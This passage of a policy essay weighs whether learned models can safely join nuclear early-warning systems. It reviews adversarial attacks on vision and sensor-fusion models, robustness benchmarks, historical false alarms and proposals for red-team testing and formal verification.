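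Failure would also be far more dangerous for the attacker than in ordinary electronic warfare. The RAF could correct its jammers and try again, but a government that launches in the mistaken belief that it has blinded its opponent's warning system can expect nuclear retaliation. It would need to be very confident that the deception would work, and experiments on a stand-in model are a weak basis for that.

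This makes it less likely that a weakness in a learned model would lead a government to start a war. It is less reassuring if the government has already decided to attack, perhaps because it fears a first strike itself. Such a government could add the deception to its plan and would lose little if it failed.

An adversary may also be able to rehearse to some extent. In the early 1960s the CIA wanted to know how small an aircraft Soviet radars could detect. In his memoir *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, Poteat (2014), an engineer who worked on the problem, describes a project called PALLADIUM. His team received a radar's signal, delayed it and sent it back, so that an aircraft appeared on the radar screen where there was none. By varying the delay smoothly, they could make this ghost follow any path, and they could also choose its apparent size. Meanwhile, a National Security Agency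 team monitored Soviet communications to find out which ghosts the operators had seen.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the team used PALLADIUM from a destroyer off Cuba to simulate an American fighter about to fly over the island. Cuban fighters took off to intercept it, and the engineers kept the simulated aircraft just ahead of them. When one pilot radioed that he had the nonexistent aircraft in sight and was about to make a firing pass, the engineers ended the simulation. Poteat writes that after these projects his group felt they knew at least as much about the Soviet radars as the Soviets did.

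So an opponent was able to practise against live early-warning radars and observe the results. But the evidence is one participant's memoir, and it concerns radars that watched for aircraft. PALLADIUM also depended on eavesdroppers hearing Soviet operators report what they saw. If a learned model had stood between the radar and the operators, the CIA would have struggled to tell whether silence meant that the model had rejected the ghost aircraft or that an officer had.

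Rehearsing a hidden missile attack would be harder. A state could alter some of its test launches and see which ones foreign governments announced, but governments may have many reasons not to announce a launch they detected. Each rehearsal would also give the defender a recording to study.

PALLADIUM supports the engineering view in another way. The CIA could put imaginary aircraft on Soviet radar screens, but it concluded that those radars would still detect and track its new spy plane, the OXCART, as soon as it came over the horizon. Eisenhower had ruled out flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that the plane would be invisible to radar, which the agency never could. The Soviet Union had good reason to keep its radars because, although they could be deceived, they were good enough to discourage the flights.

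If a radar shows an aircraft that is not there, an air force may waste a fighter patrol, but it can send another the next day. Armed forces keep sensors that can be deceived in service, which shows that they find them useful on balance, but not that they could rely on one for a decision they cannot reverse.

### Practice without a nuclear war

Falcone and colleagues argue that missile launches are too rare to train a warning model easily, and that simulations to fill the gap would depend on intelligence about foreign missiles that may be wrong. A model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

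Test flights, space launches and regional wars ease the shortage of data for the basic task of recognising a rocket. But a state may save a promising deception for when it matters most. Britain and Germany both had Window, the foil used to confuse radar, well before the Hamburg raids, and both held it back. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, was unhappy about using it until there was evidence that an improved British radar could cope with foil, presumably because it expected the Germans to use it too.

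However, peacetime launches can reveal more than the launching country intends. In late 1960 the CIA installed receivers in northern Iran for a project called MELODY. The receivers followed Soviet missiles in test flight and picked up Soviet tracking radar signals that had bounced off the missiles. Poteat writes that some of the radars were nearly a thousand miles away, far beyond the horizon. A state that wanted to test a deceptive missile in secret would risk this kind of discovery.

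Engineers can also adapt before an enemy acts. The designers of X-Gerät expected jamming from the start and planned their decoy beams accordingly. Zhang and colleagues point out that most new adversarial attacks, unlike cyberattacks, appear in academic publications, so a defender can strengthen a model against them in advance. A warning centre could run the whole cycle in peacetime, with its own specialists playing the enemy, though they could not foresee every method.

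### Testing the first attempt

This kind of preparation is the part of electronic warfare that applies best to nuclear warning. Engineers can expect an opponent to defeat the model eventually, hold some detection methods in reserve, and make repairs after false alarms. The Germans learned from the attack on Hamburg, and both armies in Ukraine learn from each other's attacks, but engineers working on nuclear warning cannot count on that chance. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how often a skilled opponent's first attempt would succeed against a warning model it had never been able to test, and nobody has published that figure.

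A government could estimate an adversary's chance of deceiving the warning chain on the first attempt by recruiting separate teams that had never seen the model. It would give each team only the information that a foreign intelligence service could plausibly collect. Each team would get one attempt to deceive an exact copy of the chain, using only changes it could make to what the sensors detect, and the officers on duty would not know when to expect the attempt.

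If 29 teams tried and all failed, the true success rate for teams of that quality would probably be below 10 percent, since a higher rate would produce 29 failures less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). This assumes that the teams' chances of success are independent, so they would need to try different methods. If several teams succeeded, being able to repair the model the following week would be little comfort. The government should also record how long the officers took to notice each successful deception, because Zhang and colleagues could not give a figure for that step.

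## Missed attacks, false alarms and the protection that several sensors give

A team trying to deceive a warning chain could aim to cause either a missed attack or a false alarm. Different opponents would want different errors, and adding a second sensor can make one error harder to cause and the other easier.

### Who would want a missed attack?

Geist and Lohn imagine a state that is planning a first strike and becomes convinced it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that its victim's AI adviser would judge to be safe, even with the missiles already in flight. The sensors could be working perfectly, and the attacker would not need to hide any rocket plumes, because the error would be in the AI's interpretation of the launches.

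Hiding an attack gains the attacker little against a country that relies on submarines at sea, but much more against one that would have to fire its silo missiles before they were destroyed. Geist and Lohn thought in 2018 that Russia was moving towards the second position. It was investing in a large new silo missile, the Sarmat, and seemed to be planning to launch during an American attack because it no longer trusted its mobile missiles to survive one.

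Against such a country, an attacker may only need to delay the warning. Suppose the warheads take 25 minutes to arrive and the victim needs 15 minutes to assess the attack, decide and send orders. A deception that lasts just over 10 minutes then succeeds, even if the victim discovers it a minute later.

Some governments worry more than others about missing a real attack. Wehsener and colleagues write that past false alarms also left Russia's military with this worry, and that China's military has feared an undetected attack since the country's split with the Soviet Union. A government with this fear might set its warning system to report a larger share of doubtful signals, which would make false alarms easier to cause.

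### Who would want a false alarm?

A state that tricked its rival into seeing an attack would invite retaliation for an attack it had not launched. The apparent attacker in a false alarm therefore usually has the least reason to cause one.

A third party might have a better reason if it hoped to gain by provoking a war between two others, which strategists call a catalytic war. Geist and Lohn describe a world in which such a plot is easier to imagine, though they do not discuss it. During the Cold War, six states had nuclear weapons, and five of them treated the sixth, the Soviet Union, as their main enemy. Nine states have them now, with several overlapping rivalries.

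The third party would have to make the attack appear to come from the right country. It could hardly produce a convincing rocket plume in another country's missile field, so it would more likely break into the data links. An intruder who could write anything into the data would not need an adversarial attack, because a recording of a real launch with the coordinates changed could fool rule-based software too. A learned model adds to this danger mainly when the intruder can make only small changes.

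False alarms could also make a missed attack more likely by discrediting the warning system. Zhang and colleagues mention this effect when discussing the search for a hidden vehicle, where decoys could overwhelm the human reviewers until the searching side has to ignore its AI altogether.

The last motive for an attack is to leave leaders unable to decide, but Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data could lead to inadvertent escalation. If commanders stop trusting their warning and communications systems, they may feel more pressure to use their weapons before they lose them. An opponent who wanted hesitation could provoke a launch instead, which is a strong reason not to try this against a nuclear state.

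RAND's results on hiding objects do not apply to false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work. A pattern the size of a football field is too large for a vehicle to carry, but a pattern meant to create a phantom object doesn't have to move, so its builder could leave it on the ground.

Human review protects better against false alarms than against missed attacks. The reviewers in RAND's scenario looked only at what the models had reported, so they could reject a false detection but would never learn about a vehicle that the models had missed. The study tested missed detections, the error that human review is worst at catching. Warning officers are in a similar position to these reviewers if a model filters the data before they receive it. But they would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

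### Many frames from one camera

The simplest way to check a model's output is to look again with the same sensor. Zhang and colleagues consider an attack that hides a moving vehicle from the model in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the model still gets one frame right every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for a clever program to track the vehicle accurately.

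In a note, they add that this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that failure in one frame does not make failure in the next more likely. A minute of video contains 1,800 frames, so under this assumption the chance of hiding the vehicle for the whole minute is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about 1 in 70 million.

However, two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene from almost the same angle, so a pattern that works in the first will probably work in the second. The RAND team's own patches depended heavily on the drone's height, so frames from the same height tended to succeed or fail together. The table shows how much this correlation matters. In every row, the attack succeeds in 99 percent of frames on average.

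| How the frames fail | Chance of hiding the vehicle for a full minute |
|---|---|
| Each frame separately | About 1 in 70 million |
| In blocks of 10 seconds | 94% |
| All together for the minute | 99% |

In the middle row, the model still gets 1 frame in 100 right on average, but the correct frames come in bursts of 300, with an average of about 17 minutes between bursts. The figure of "one correct detection every 3.3 seconds" is therefore only an average. The true degree of correlation is probably between the extremes, and only a test on real video could measure it.

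Letting the tracking program use isolated detections also involves a trade-off. If it can build a track from 1 correct frame in 100, an opponent may be able to create a false track by placing a phantom in 1 frame in 100, provided the phantoms line up along a plausible path. A program that requires many detections in a row would reject those phantoms, but it would also reject the scattered correct frames that RAND's argument relies on.

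A large missile attack gives the model many objects to detect as well as many frames. Suppose an opponent launches 200 missiles and the model has a 99 percent chance of missing each one. If the misses were independent, the model would detect two missiles on average and would have about a 13 percent chance of missing all 200. But the same model examines every plume, and a disguise that works for one missile will probably work for others of the same type.

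Detecting two missiles out of 200 might not help much. An attacker who hid most of a large strike could leave officers with a warning of a small attack, like the one Petrov dismissed as a false alarm in 1983.

### Sensors that fail together

Zhang and colleagues place more hope in combining different kinds of sensors. A printed patch that hides a vehicle from a camera will not hide it from radar or stop anyone from intercepting its radio messages. But they warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors may fail, and give a fatal accident as an example.

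On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues, citing the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, write that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. They conclude that a situation that is unusual for one system can also be unusual for another, so both may be wrong at once and outvote the third.

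Their account also describes a fault in how the software tracked the pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, it changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her movement. When it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

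The RAND team also suspected that the car's software relied on whichever sensor had just reported instead of really combining their data. The accident is therefore better evidence that bad software can waste good sensor data than that different sensors tend to fail together. It also involved no attempt to deceive the sensors.

Zhang and colleagues recommend fusion software that keeps an updated record of the objects around it and tries to match each new detection to one of them. This would have helped in Tempe. But if an opponent gets a false object into the record, it may affect how the software interprets later data.

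### Experiments on combined sensors

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were "currently limited to a single modality", meaning one kind of sensor. This was already out of date. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2021 physical test in which Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to deceive a camera and lidar at the same time. The objects evaded every camera-lidar detector the team tested. According to the same survey, Li and colleagues used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together in 2024.

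An attacker does not always have to deceive every sensor, because a second sensor protects only against errors it can check. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, sends false signals only to the lidar. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points along its line of sight to a real car agree with the picture while putting the car at the wrong distance. The attack compromised all eight perception programs in the test, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

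The most recent experiment suggests that a learned fusion model can make poor use of its second sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They used recorded drives and disturbed only one sensor at a time.

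Even moderate disturbances to the camera images badly degraded the combined output, and correct data from the untouched radar did not prevent this. Disturbing the radar data did much less damage, especially in object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend heavily on the detailed camera images but filter the sparse radar points and give them less weight.

The camera attacks were also crude. They used ordinary blur, blur like that from a shaking camera, and distortion from an extra lens, and none required access to the model. This agrees with RAND's finding that simple interference can do a great deal of damage, but it weakens RAND's hope that a second sensor will make up for that damage.

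These experiments mostly concern degraded or missed detections. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attempt to make both camera and lidar detect an object that wasn't there. The experimenters pasted an object into the camera image in recorded driving data and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The fusion logic accepted the false object as real. A real attacker would have the harder task of producing both signals with lasers and electromagnetic interference. The experiment shows that two matching forgeries can fool software that checks for agreement between sensors, but it does not show that anyone could produce them on a road.

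In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. Only six attacked fusion, the stage that combines data from several sensors. Several papers demonstrated an attack on one sensor and recommended fusion as a defence without testing it. Most of the studies used simulations or recorded data, so neither the attacks nor the proposed defence has had much testing outdoors.

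None of this research involves missile warning, where the sensors have much less in common. A car's camera and lidar observe the same surface at the same moment from nearly the same place, so one oddly shaped object can deceive both. A warning satellite detects hot exhaust while a missile's motors burn. Minutes later, a radar thousands of kilometres away detects the missile's body and warheads, so no 3D-printed object could deceive both sensors.

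### What different physics protects

This difference underlies the best argument for relying on dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. To fake an attack, an opponent would need a heat source that resembles a rocket motor in a plausible launch area, and then, minutes later, radar echoes on a path consistent with that launch. The CIA's PALLADIUM project could make a false aircraft appear on a single Soviet radar, but a fake missile attack would have to produce consistent signals across satellites and radars on different continents. Doing this with physical signals alone would be extremely hard.

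Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack gives much less protection against missed attacks than against false alarms. An opponent has to deceive both sensors to create a confirmed false alarm, but only one to stop a real attack from being confirmed. If a report from either sensor were enough, one deception could cause a false alarm, and hiding an attack would take two. No rule for combining two yes-or-no reports makes both errors harder to cause than they would be with a single sensor.

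American practice may reduce this trade-off if a satellite report alone is enough to wake the president. Deceiving the radars would then leave leaders awake but uncertain, which is much better than no warning. That uncertainty might still be enough for an attacker who needs only ten minutes of delay.

The attacker can also choose a direction that the second sensor doesn't cover. If a missile approaches the United States from the south, deceiving the satellites could be enough.

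Even when both sensors are working, the same software or the same people eventually handle their reports. A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. Even a small amount of sharing can remove most of the benefit of using several sensors, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an infrared channel and a radar channel each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that both do so on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, which is about once in 2,700 years.

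Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. The probability of a double false alarm from the shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The remaining false alarms coincide by chance with a probability of (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.09 in 100,000. The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, so a double false alarm happens about once in 54 years. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so improving the sensors in other ways would barely reduce it.

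Learned models could make the infrared and radar channels fail together in several ways. Engineers might train both models on the same simulated attacks, so both would inherit the simulator's mistakes. One contractor might use the same design for both. Both channels might also feed a single fusion model. Khan and colleagues make this last point about vehicles, which also depend on the logic that combines their sensors.

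Supporters of exclusion can therefore accept the case for different sensors and still reject learned fusion. Avin and Amadae take this position, asking for redundant sensors but no machine learning. Zhang and colleagues instead want AI to combine the sensors, because an attacker without access to the data would find it much harder to trick three kinds at once.

Both can be right about different designs. Adding a sensor makes deception harder if its report can reach the officers without passing through the model. If every report goes through the model, the extra sensor may add little protection, as the camera tests suggest. An analyst who favours conditions could allow a learned model in the infrared channel, keep the radar channel on separate software, and have officers compare the two. A deceived infrared model could then raise an unconfirmed alarm or delay the first warning, but it could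 not change the radar report.

This arrangement gives up some of the benefit of fusion, since a fusion model may detect a faint but consistent signal that neither channel would report alone. The model could still do this fairly safely if it provided a third report beside the two separate ones. Officers would then need a rule, set in advance, for what to do when the model's report conflicts with both of the others.

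### From accidents to deliberate attacks

The 5 percent in the two-channel example describes accidents, and engineers could in principle estimate it by counting how often the channels fail together. An opponent would deliberately look for the shared cause, so his chance of success may depend little on how often that cause produces accidents.

The risk from a deliberate attack is the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an opponent tries to deceive the warning system in a given decade, and a 10 percent chance that an attempt would work. The chance of a successful deception in that decade is then 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. These numbers are also invented. A government would have to estimate the first one from intelligence about its opponents, because it cannot count attempts that have not happened.

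Each error needs its own calculation. A state would try to cause a missed attack mainly when it had decided, or nearly decided, on a first strike. A third party might try to cause a false alarm at any time, but would find a crisis more promising, since officers who already expect an attack may accept weaker evidence. The chance of success also differs, because the rule for combining the sensors determines how many the opponent must deceive to cause each error.

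A state is more likely to attempt a deception if it expects to succeed. Geist and Lohn worry that a state could start a war because it believed, even wrongly, that it had found a launch pattern the warning system would classify as safe. A backup sensor the attacker did not know about would help detect that attack but would not discourage it.

A government therefore has a reason to let opponents know that a second, separate warning channel exists. It can still follow Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep the model's weights and training data secret, because an opponent doesn't need to know how the model works to understand that deceiving it will not be enough.

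## How much robustness is enough, and compared with which alternative

A government that keeps its warning channels separate still has to decide whether a particular learned model is good enough to use in one of them. That depends on how robust engineers can make the model and what they compare it with.

### Progress on a collection of tiny photographs

The most complete record of progress comes from CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures that RAND used to test how much an attacker needs to know. Researchers report each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attacker who knows the whole model has altered every picture. In the most common version of the test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 percent.

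RAND's small network had no defence, and a similar attack cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent. The leading defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model while it learns and train it to label the altered pictures correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this the standard approach in 2017, with a model that correctly labelled a little under half of the attacked pictures. By 2023 the best score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was about 71 percent.

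Would bigger models and more data close the rest of the gap? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They fitted the networks' errors to a formula, which for pictures of perfect quality is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a measure of error, N is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants the team estimated from its experiments. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. The team estimates that E limits robust accuracy to about 90 percent.

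The formula also helped them divide their computing power better between network size and data, and their best model reached 74 percent. They estimated that reaching 90 percent would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Their best model had needed a little over 10²¹ calculations.

In a small study, Bartoldson and his co-authors estimated that people label about 90 percent of the attacked pictures correctly, because in roughly one case in ten the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A fair benchmark for a model is therefore about 90 percent rather than 100.

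Progress since then has been slight. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel 2026) examined 98 defended models for this test, and the most robust scored 75.28 percent. None of the 98 is newer than 2024. Researchers may have reached a plateau, or they may have moved on to other problems.

Even the 75 percent figure may be too high. The record belongs to MeanSparse, a method that adds a component to a trained network to damp small variations. On a harder set of pictures with 100 classes, MeanSparse scored 44.8 percent against the standard attacks. RobustBench now lists it at 42.3 percent because an attack tailored to the added component was more effective. The same network scores 42.7 percent without the component, so the component no longer appears to improve robustness.

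Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. The record-holder for robustness on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model manages 99.5 percent, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of the difference comes from the older designs that defended models tend to use. But when Bunzel compared 184 defended models, across four tests, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, only two of the defended models were more accurate, each by about 0.4 percentage points.

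Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one somewhat reduces the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy on attacked ones. One such hybrid classifies 95.2 percent of unaltered pictures and 69.7 percent of attacked ones correctly. Engineers can choose which kind of accuracy to favor, but no model on the leaderboard avoids the trade-off.

### From photographs to rocket plumes

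A robust accuracy of 75 percent does not mean that a warning model would detect three out of four disguised missiles, because the benchmark is too harsh on the model in one respect and too lenient in another. The benchmark's attacker knows the model completely and adjusts every pixel after the camera has taken the picture, which is far more than someone altering a missile could do. But he can change each pixel by only about 3 percent. A state that builds its own missiles can choose the fuel, burn time and flight path, and may change the plume's brightness by much more than that.

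CIFAR-10 also has equal numbers of pictures in each of its ten classes, whereas a warning satellite detects very few launches among many harmless heat sources. Suppose it records 100,000 harmless events in a year. A model that mistook 0.5 percent of them for launches would produce 500 false reports, and one that mistook 6.4 percent would produce 6,400.

Those error rates are for the two CIFAR-10 models, and there is no reason to expect the same rates with infrared data. But the trade-off itself may well carry over. If it does, protecting a warning centre against an opponent who may never appear could overwhelm its officers with false reports every day.

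So the benchmark settles little about physical deception of a warning sensor. But supporters of exclusion can rightly point out that after years of work on a much simpler task, where results are easy to measure, researchers have not made a model that resists small changes as well as people do.

### What a learned model would have done in 1979, 1980 and 1983

People who would judge a learned model against today's warning system often have past false alarms in mind, so the causes of the famous ones are worth checking.

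On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no launch in either, and ended the alert within minutes.

A model that recognised rocket plumes would have made no difference, because the sensors were working properly. A fusion model further along the chain might even have made things worse, because the scenario imitated a real attack and the model would presumably have identified it as one. The remedy was to compare the screens with the sensors, which doesn't require machine learning.

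On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false numbers of incoming missiles into messages to other command centres. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason, different centres received different figures, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. A model trained to notice strange data might have flagged the messages, but an ordinary error-checking code would have flagged them too, and it is cheaper and gives an opponent nothing new to exploit.

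The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 makes a better case for machine learning, because the warning system mistook sunlit clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm before he could be sure, and Soviet radars later found no missiles. A classifier trained on recordings of both could learn to tell sunlit clouds from rocket motors. Geist and Lohn mention this episode when they suggest that AI could make early warning more reliable.

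The satellites were fairly new in 1983, however, and the reflection depended on an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Earlier recordings might have contained nothing like it, so a model trained on them could have made the same mistake.

A learned model with the right training data would plausibly have helped in one of the three years, which is less than people who cite these episodes tend to assume. The episodes are also unrepresentative, because most of a classifier's benefit would probably come from ambiguous signals that officers resolve routinely, which nobody writes about and outsiders cannot count.

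### Fewer accidents, and a failure that an opponent can choose

One natural standard is that a model must be better than today's system. Geist and Lohn come close to it when they predict that AI will eventually make fewer mistakes than humans, though still some, and will therefore be stabilising. The rival standard requires proof that an opponent cannot make the model fail. A model that does very well by the first standard can still do badly by the second.

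Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, tested a well-known image network that was right 89 percent of the time. Its accuracy stayed at 89 percent when they added random noise to the pictures, but fell to 18 percent when they added noise of the same strength and chose its direction.

The team found the same kind of weakness in models for weather forecasting, chemistry and the flow of air over wings. Their claim that classical methods never show it is too strong, because a hand-written weighted sum can fail in the same way. In one of their results, a physics model whose only input was temperature sometimes suffered more from random noise than from deliberately chosen noise. This fits the arithmetic of the invented classifier with 100 readings, where the attacker's advantage grew with the number of inputs. A warning model that uses a few measured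 quantities should therefore give an opponent less room to manipulate it than one that reads whole images.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the choice of yardstick matters. If the present software accidentally causes two serious false alarms per decade and a learned model would cause 0.5, the model prevents 1.5 accidental alarms per decade. If there is a 2 percent chance per decade that an opponent tries to make the system fail, and the attempt would succeed 35 percent of the time against the model and 5 percent against the present software, the model adds 0.02 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.006 deliberately caused failures per decade.

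The model has fewer failures in total, but it is the worse choice if one deliberate failure does more harm than 250 accidental ones (1.5 ÷ 0.006). This is plausible because officers caught the American false alarms quickly, in peacetime, with working sensors to consult, whereas an opponent would choose the moment when officers were least able to catch an error.

A comparison with today's system is still the right kind of question, as long as it includes deliberate failures on both sides.

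Geist and Lohn remark that foreseeing every attack is an "impossibly tall order" with any military system. This is a strong reply to someone who wants a complete list of attacks before accepting a learned model, but it does less to show that any particular model is good enough.

Testers may miss more weaknesses in a learned model than in a radar. An opponent looking for a weakness in a radar has to build equipment and bring it within range, but he can try millions of variations on a stand-in model using only a computer. There is a case against requiring absolute proof of robustness before a model is used, but it doesn't settle how far short of that proof a model may fall.

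### What a proof would cover

Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for the stricter standard in "Is AI 'Worth the Squeeze' for NC3?", an essay in the Center for Strategic and International Studies collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025). He thinks good average performance is not enough where even minor errors can be catastrophic, and that decision-makers need assurance about how a system behaves in the worst case.

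He doubts that testing can provide it, and uses self-driving cars to explain why. A human driver has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in each hour on the road. To show that a self-driving car is 1,000 times safer, its makers would need about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years. If they changed the software, they would have to start again.

Paul Scharre, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), points out that self-driving cars still occasionally make lethal mistakes, even though they have plenty of real data to learn from, unlike an AI meant to identify a nuclear strike.

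By the same arithmetic, a government would need about 300 years of operation without a serious false alarm to be 95 percent confident that a warning model causes one less than once a century. It could shorten the wait by replaying old sensor recordings, if it has kept enough of them. But every retrained version would need its own test. Engineers who repair a model within days, as those who compare warning with electronic warfare recommend, would lose their evidence that it is safe each time.

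Fishberg would rely more on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. He writes that civil engineers specify a bridge's load, model the materials and calculate whether it will hold, rather than piling on weight to see whether it collapses. If someone later replaces a part, engineers may only need to check that the new part meets the proof's assumptions, not repeat the whole test.

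Such a proof works for the invented classifier, which gave one launch a total of +4. If nobody can shift any reading by more than *s*, the total can fall by at most 100 × 0.5 × *s*, or 50*s*. As long as *s* is below 0.08, the total stays above zero and the classifier reports the launch. The proof covers every combination of shifts within that limit, including those no tester would think of, which is what Geist and Lohn said testers could not do.

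Now suppose the opponent shifts only nine readings, but by 1.0 each. The total falls by 4.5, to −0.5, and the launch goes undetected. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover this attack. Fishberg calls this the Achilles' heel of the method, since a guarantee is only as good as the model and the requirements behind it. He also acknowledges that certifying neural networks is a new field with open questions.

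He sorts the possible uses of AI in nuclear command into levels from 0 to 5, adapting a standard for self-driving cars:

| Level | Use | Fishberg's view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Traditional signal processing with set thresholds | Long in service and well understood |
| 1 | Machine learning added to the processing of sensor data | Strong guarantees possible |
| 2 | Summarising information | No comparable guarantee; may distort what people believe |
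| 3 | Recommending actions | No comparable guarantee; may distort what people choose |
| 4 | Gathering information and recommending actions, with human approval | Approval may become a rubber stamp |
| 5 | Fully automated launch | Best avoided altogether |

The important boundary lies between Levels 1 and 2. Engineers can write exact requirements for sensor readings because they are numbers, but nobody can do so for a fair summary of a crisis. By this test, a learned model in an infrared channel has better prospects than a chatbot that briefs the president.

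However, Fishberg may be too hopeful about detecting launches. The distance between a car and a pedestrian can be measured, but identifying a rocket requires a judgment about what a pattern means. If engineers could state exactly what separates every plume from every patch of sunlit cloud, they would hardly need a model to learn the difference. They might prove that small changes to the input cannot reverse the model's answer, but it is much harder to prove that the original answer was right.

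He thinks AI will almost inevitably enter parts of nuclear command, but he would extend the taboo on nuclear weapons to "unverifiable AI". He would therefore allow some learned models in warning systems and exclude others, depending on what their makers can prove.

### Proposals for a pass mark

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* focuses more on who should do the testing. It proposes that five American defence and nuclear bodies, including STRATCOM and DARPA, write a standard framework, which STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for nuclear weapons and currently has few members with a background in AI.

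The framework would test how often a system makes things up, using data close to what it would receive in service. It would test the operators along with the system, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It would also simulate "a range of known attacks" to see how the system and its operators cope.

These are sensible tests, and the one with tired operators is better than much of what is called human oversight. But the memo does not say what result would disqualify a system, so two agencies could run the same tests, get the same figures and reach opposite decisions. The word "known" also limits the tests, because an opponent who has prepared for years may well use something new.

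Geist and Lohn propose a tougher condition for AI that advises on escalation. They say its designers should try to make it secure even if an enemy obtains the algorithm, because it is dangerous to assume that one can't. They also imagine an AI so robust that a government could share it with its adversary, which might make miscalculation nearly impossible.

RAND's later study advised keeping a model's weights secret. A government can do that and still test the model as though the enemy had a copy. Even the record-holder for robustness on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark would fail such a test, since an attacker with full knowledge of the model can defeat it on about one picture in four.

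None of these proposals is complete, but they fit together reasonably well. A government could set pass marks for three kinds of evidence: accidental errors on replayed recordings, a proof that covers the changes an opponent could physically make to a plume, and the success rate of independent teams who each get one attempt to fool the system. It would have to set the pass marks before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be strongly tempted to move them.

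### Results that should change minds

Some supporters of exclusion could accept a model that did well on all three. Avin and Amadae based their ban on what machine learning "currently" cannot offer, and Shanahan asks for rigorous attempts to break the systems. A proof with realistic limits, together with a long run of failed first attempts to break the model, would address much of their concern. This evidence would not satisfy Saltini, who wants models to be fully explainable, and Tamburrini could still reply that one rare error may be enough.

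People who see adversarial attack as an ordinary engineering risk should reconsider if outsiders could fool a realistic plume model on the first try, without inside information and by changing only what the sensor sees. Even a success rate of one in ten would be hard to dismiss. But such an attack would count against the learned model only if the present software classified the same scene correctly.

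For those who favour conditions, the decisive results would come from testing officers, models and sensors together. The conditions would offer very little protection if officers missed most of the errors that testers planted, or if a deceived infrared model regularly led them to disregard a correct radar report. There would be a case for giving a fusion model a larger role if it kept giving correct assessments while testers attacked one of its sensors, which the camera-and-radar models for cars failed to do.

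Nobody has published how today's rule-based software performs when the same teams attack it, and all three camps need that result. If the software failed as often as a learned model, the case for keeping it as the cautious choice would be much weaker. A lower rate of accidental errors would be a weak reason to switch to a learned model if the teams could hardly ever deceive the present software.

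## How positions changed after 2022

The debate has shifted since 2022, although nobody has published the test results that ought to settle it. Some of the shift comes from new participants or new questions, which can look like a change of mind. The best way to tell whether people have changed their minds is to compare what the same people wrote at different times.

### Andrew Lohn's two RAND papers

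In 2018, Lohn and Edward Geist wrote up RAND's nuclear workshops, where some researchers expected learned models to stay easy to deceive for years. In 2022, Lohn, Zhang and five others found in a RAND report that many attacks designed to deceive such models were too hard to use in practice. RAND's summary of that report, published on 12 December 2022, says academic papers suggest that most of the Pentagon's AI systems are "in constant peril", but that many of the attacks are "operationally infeasible".

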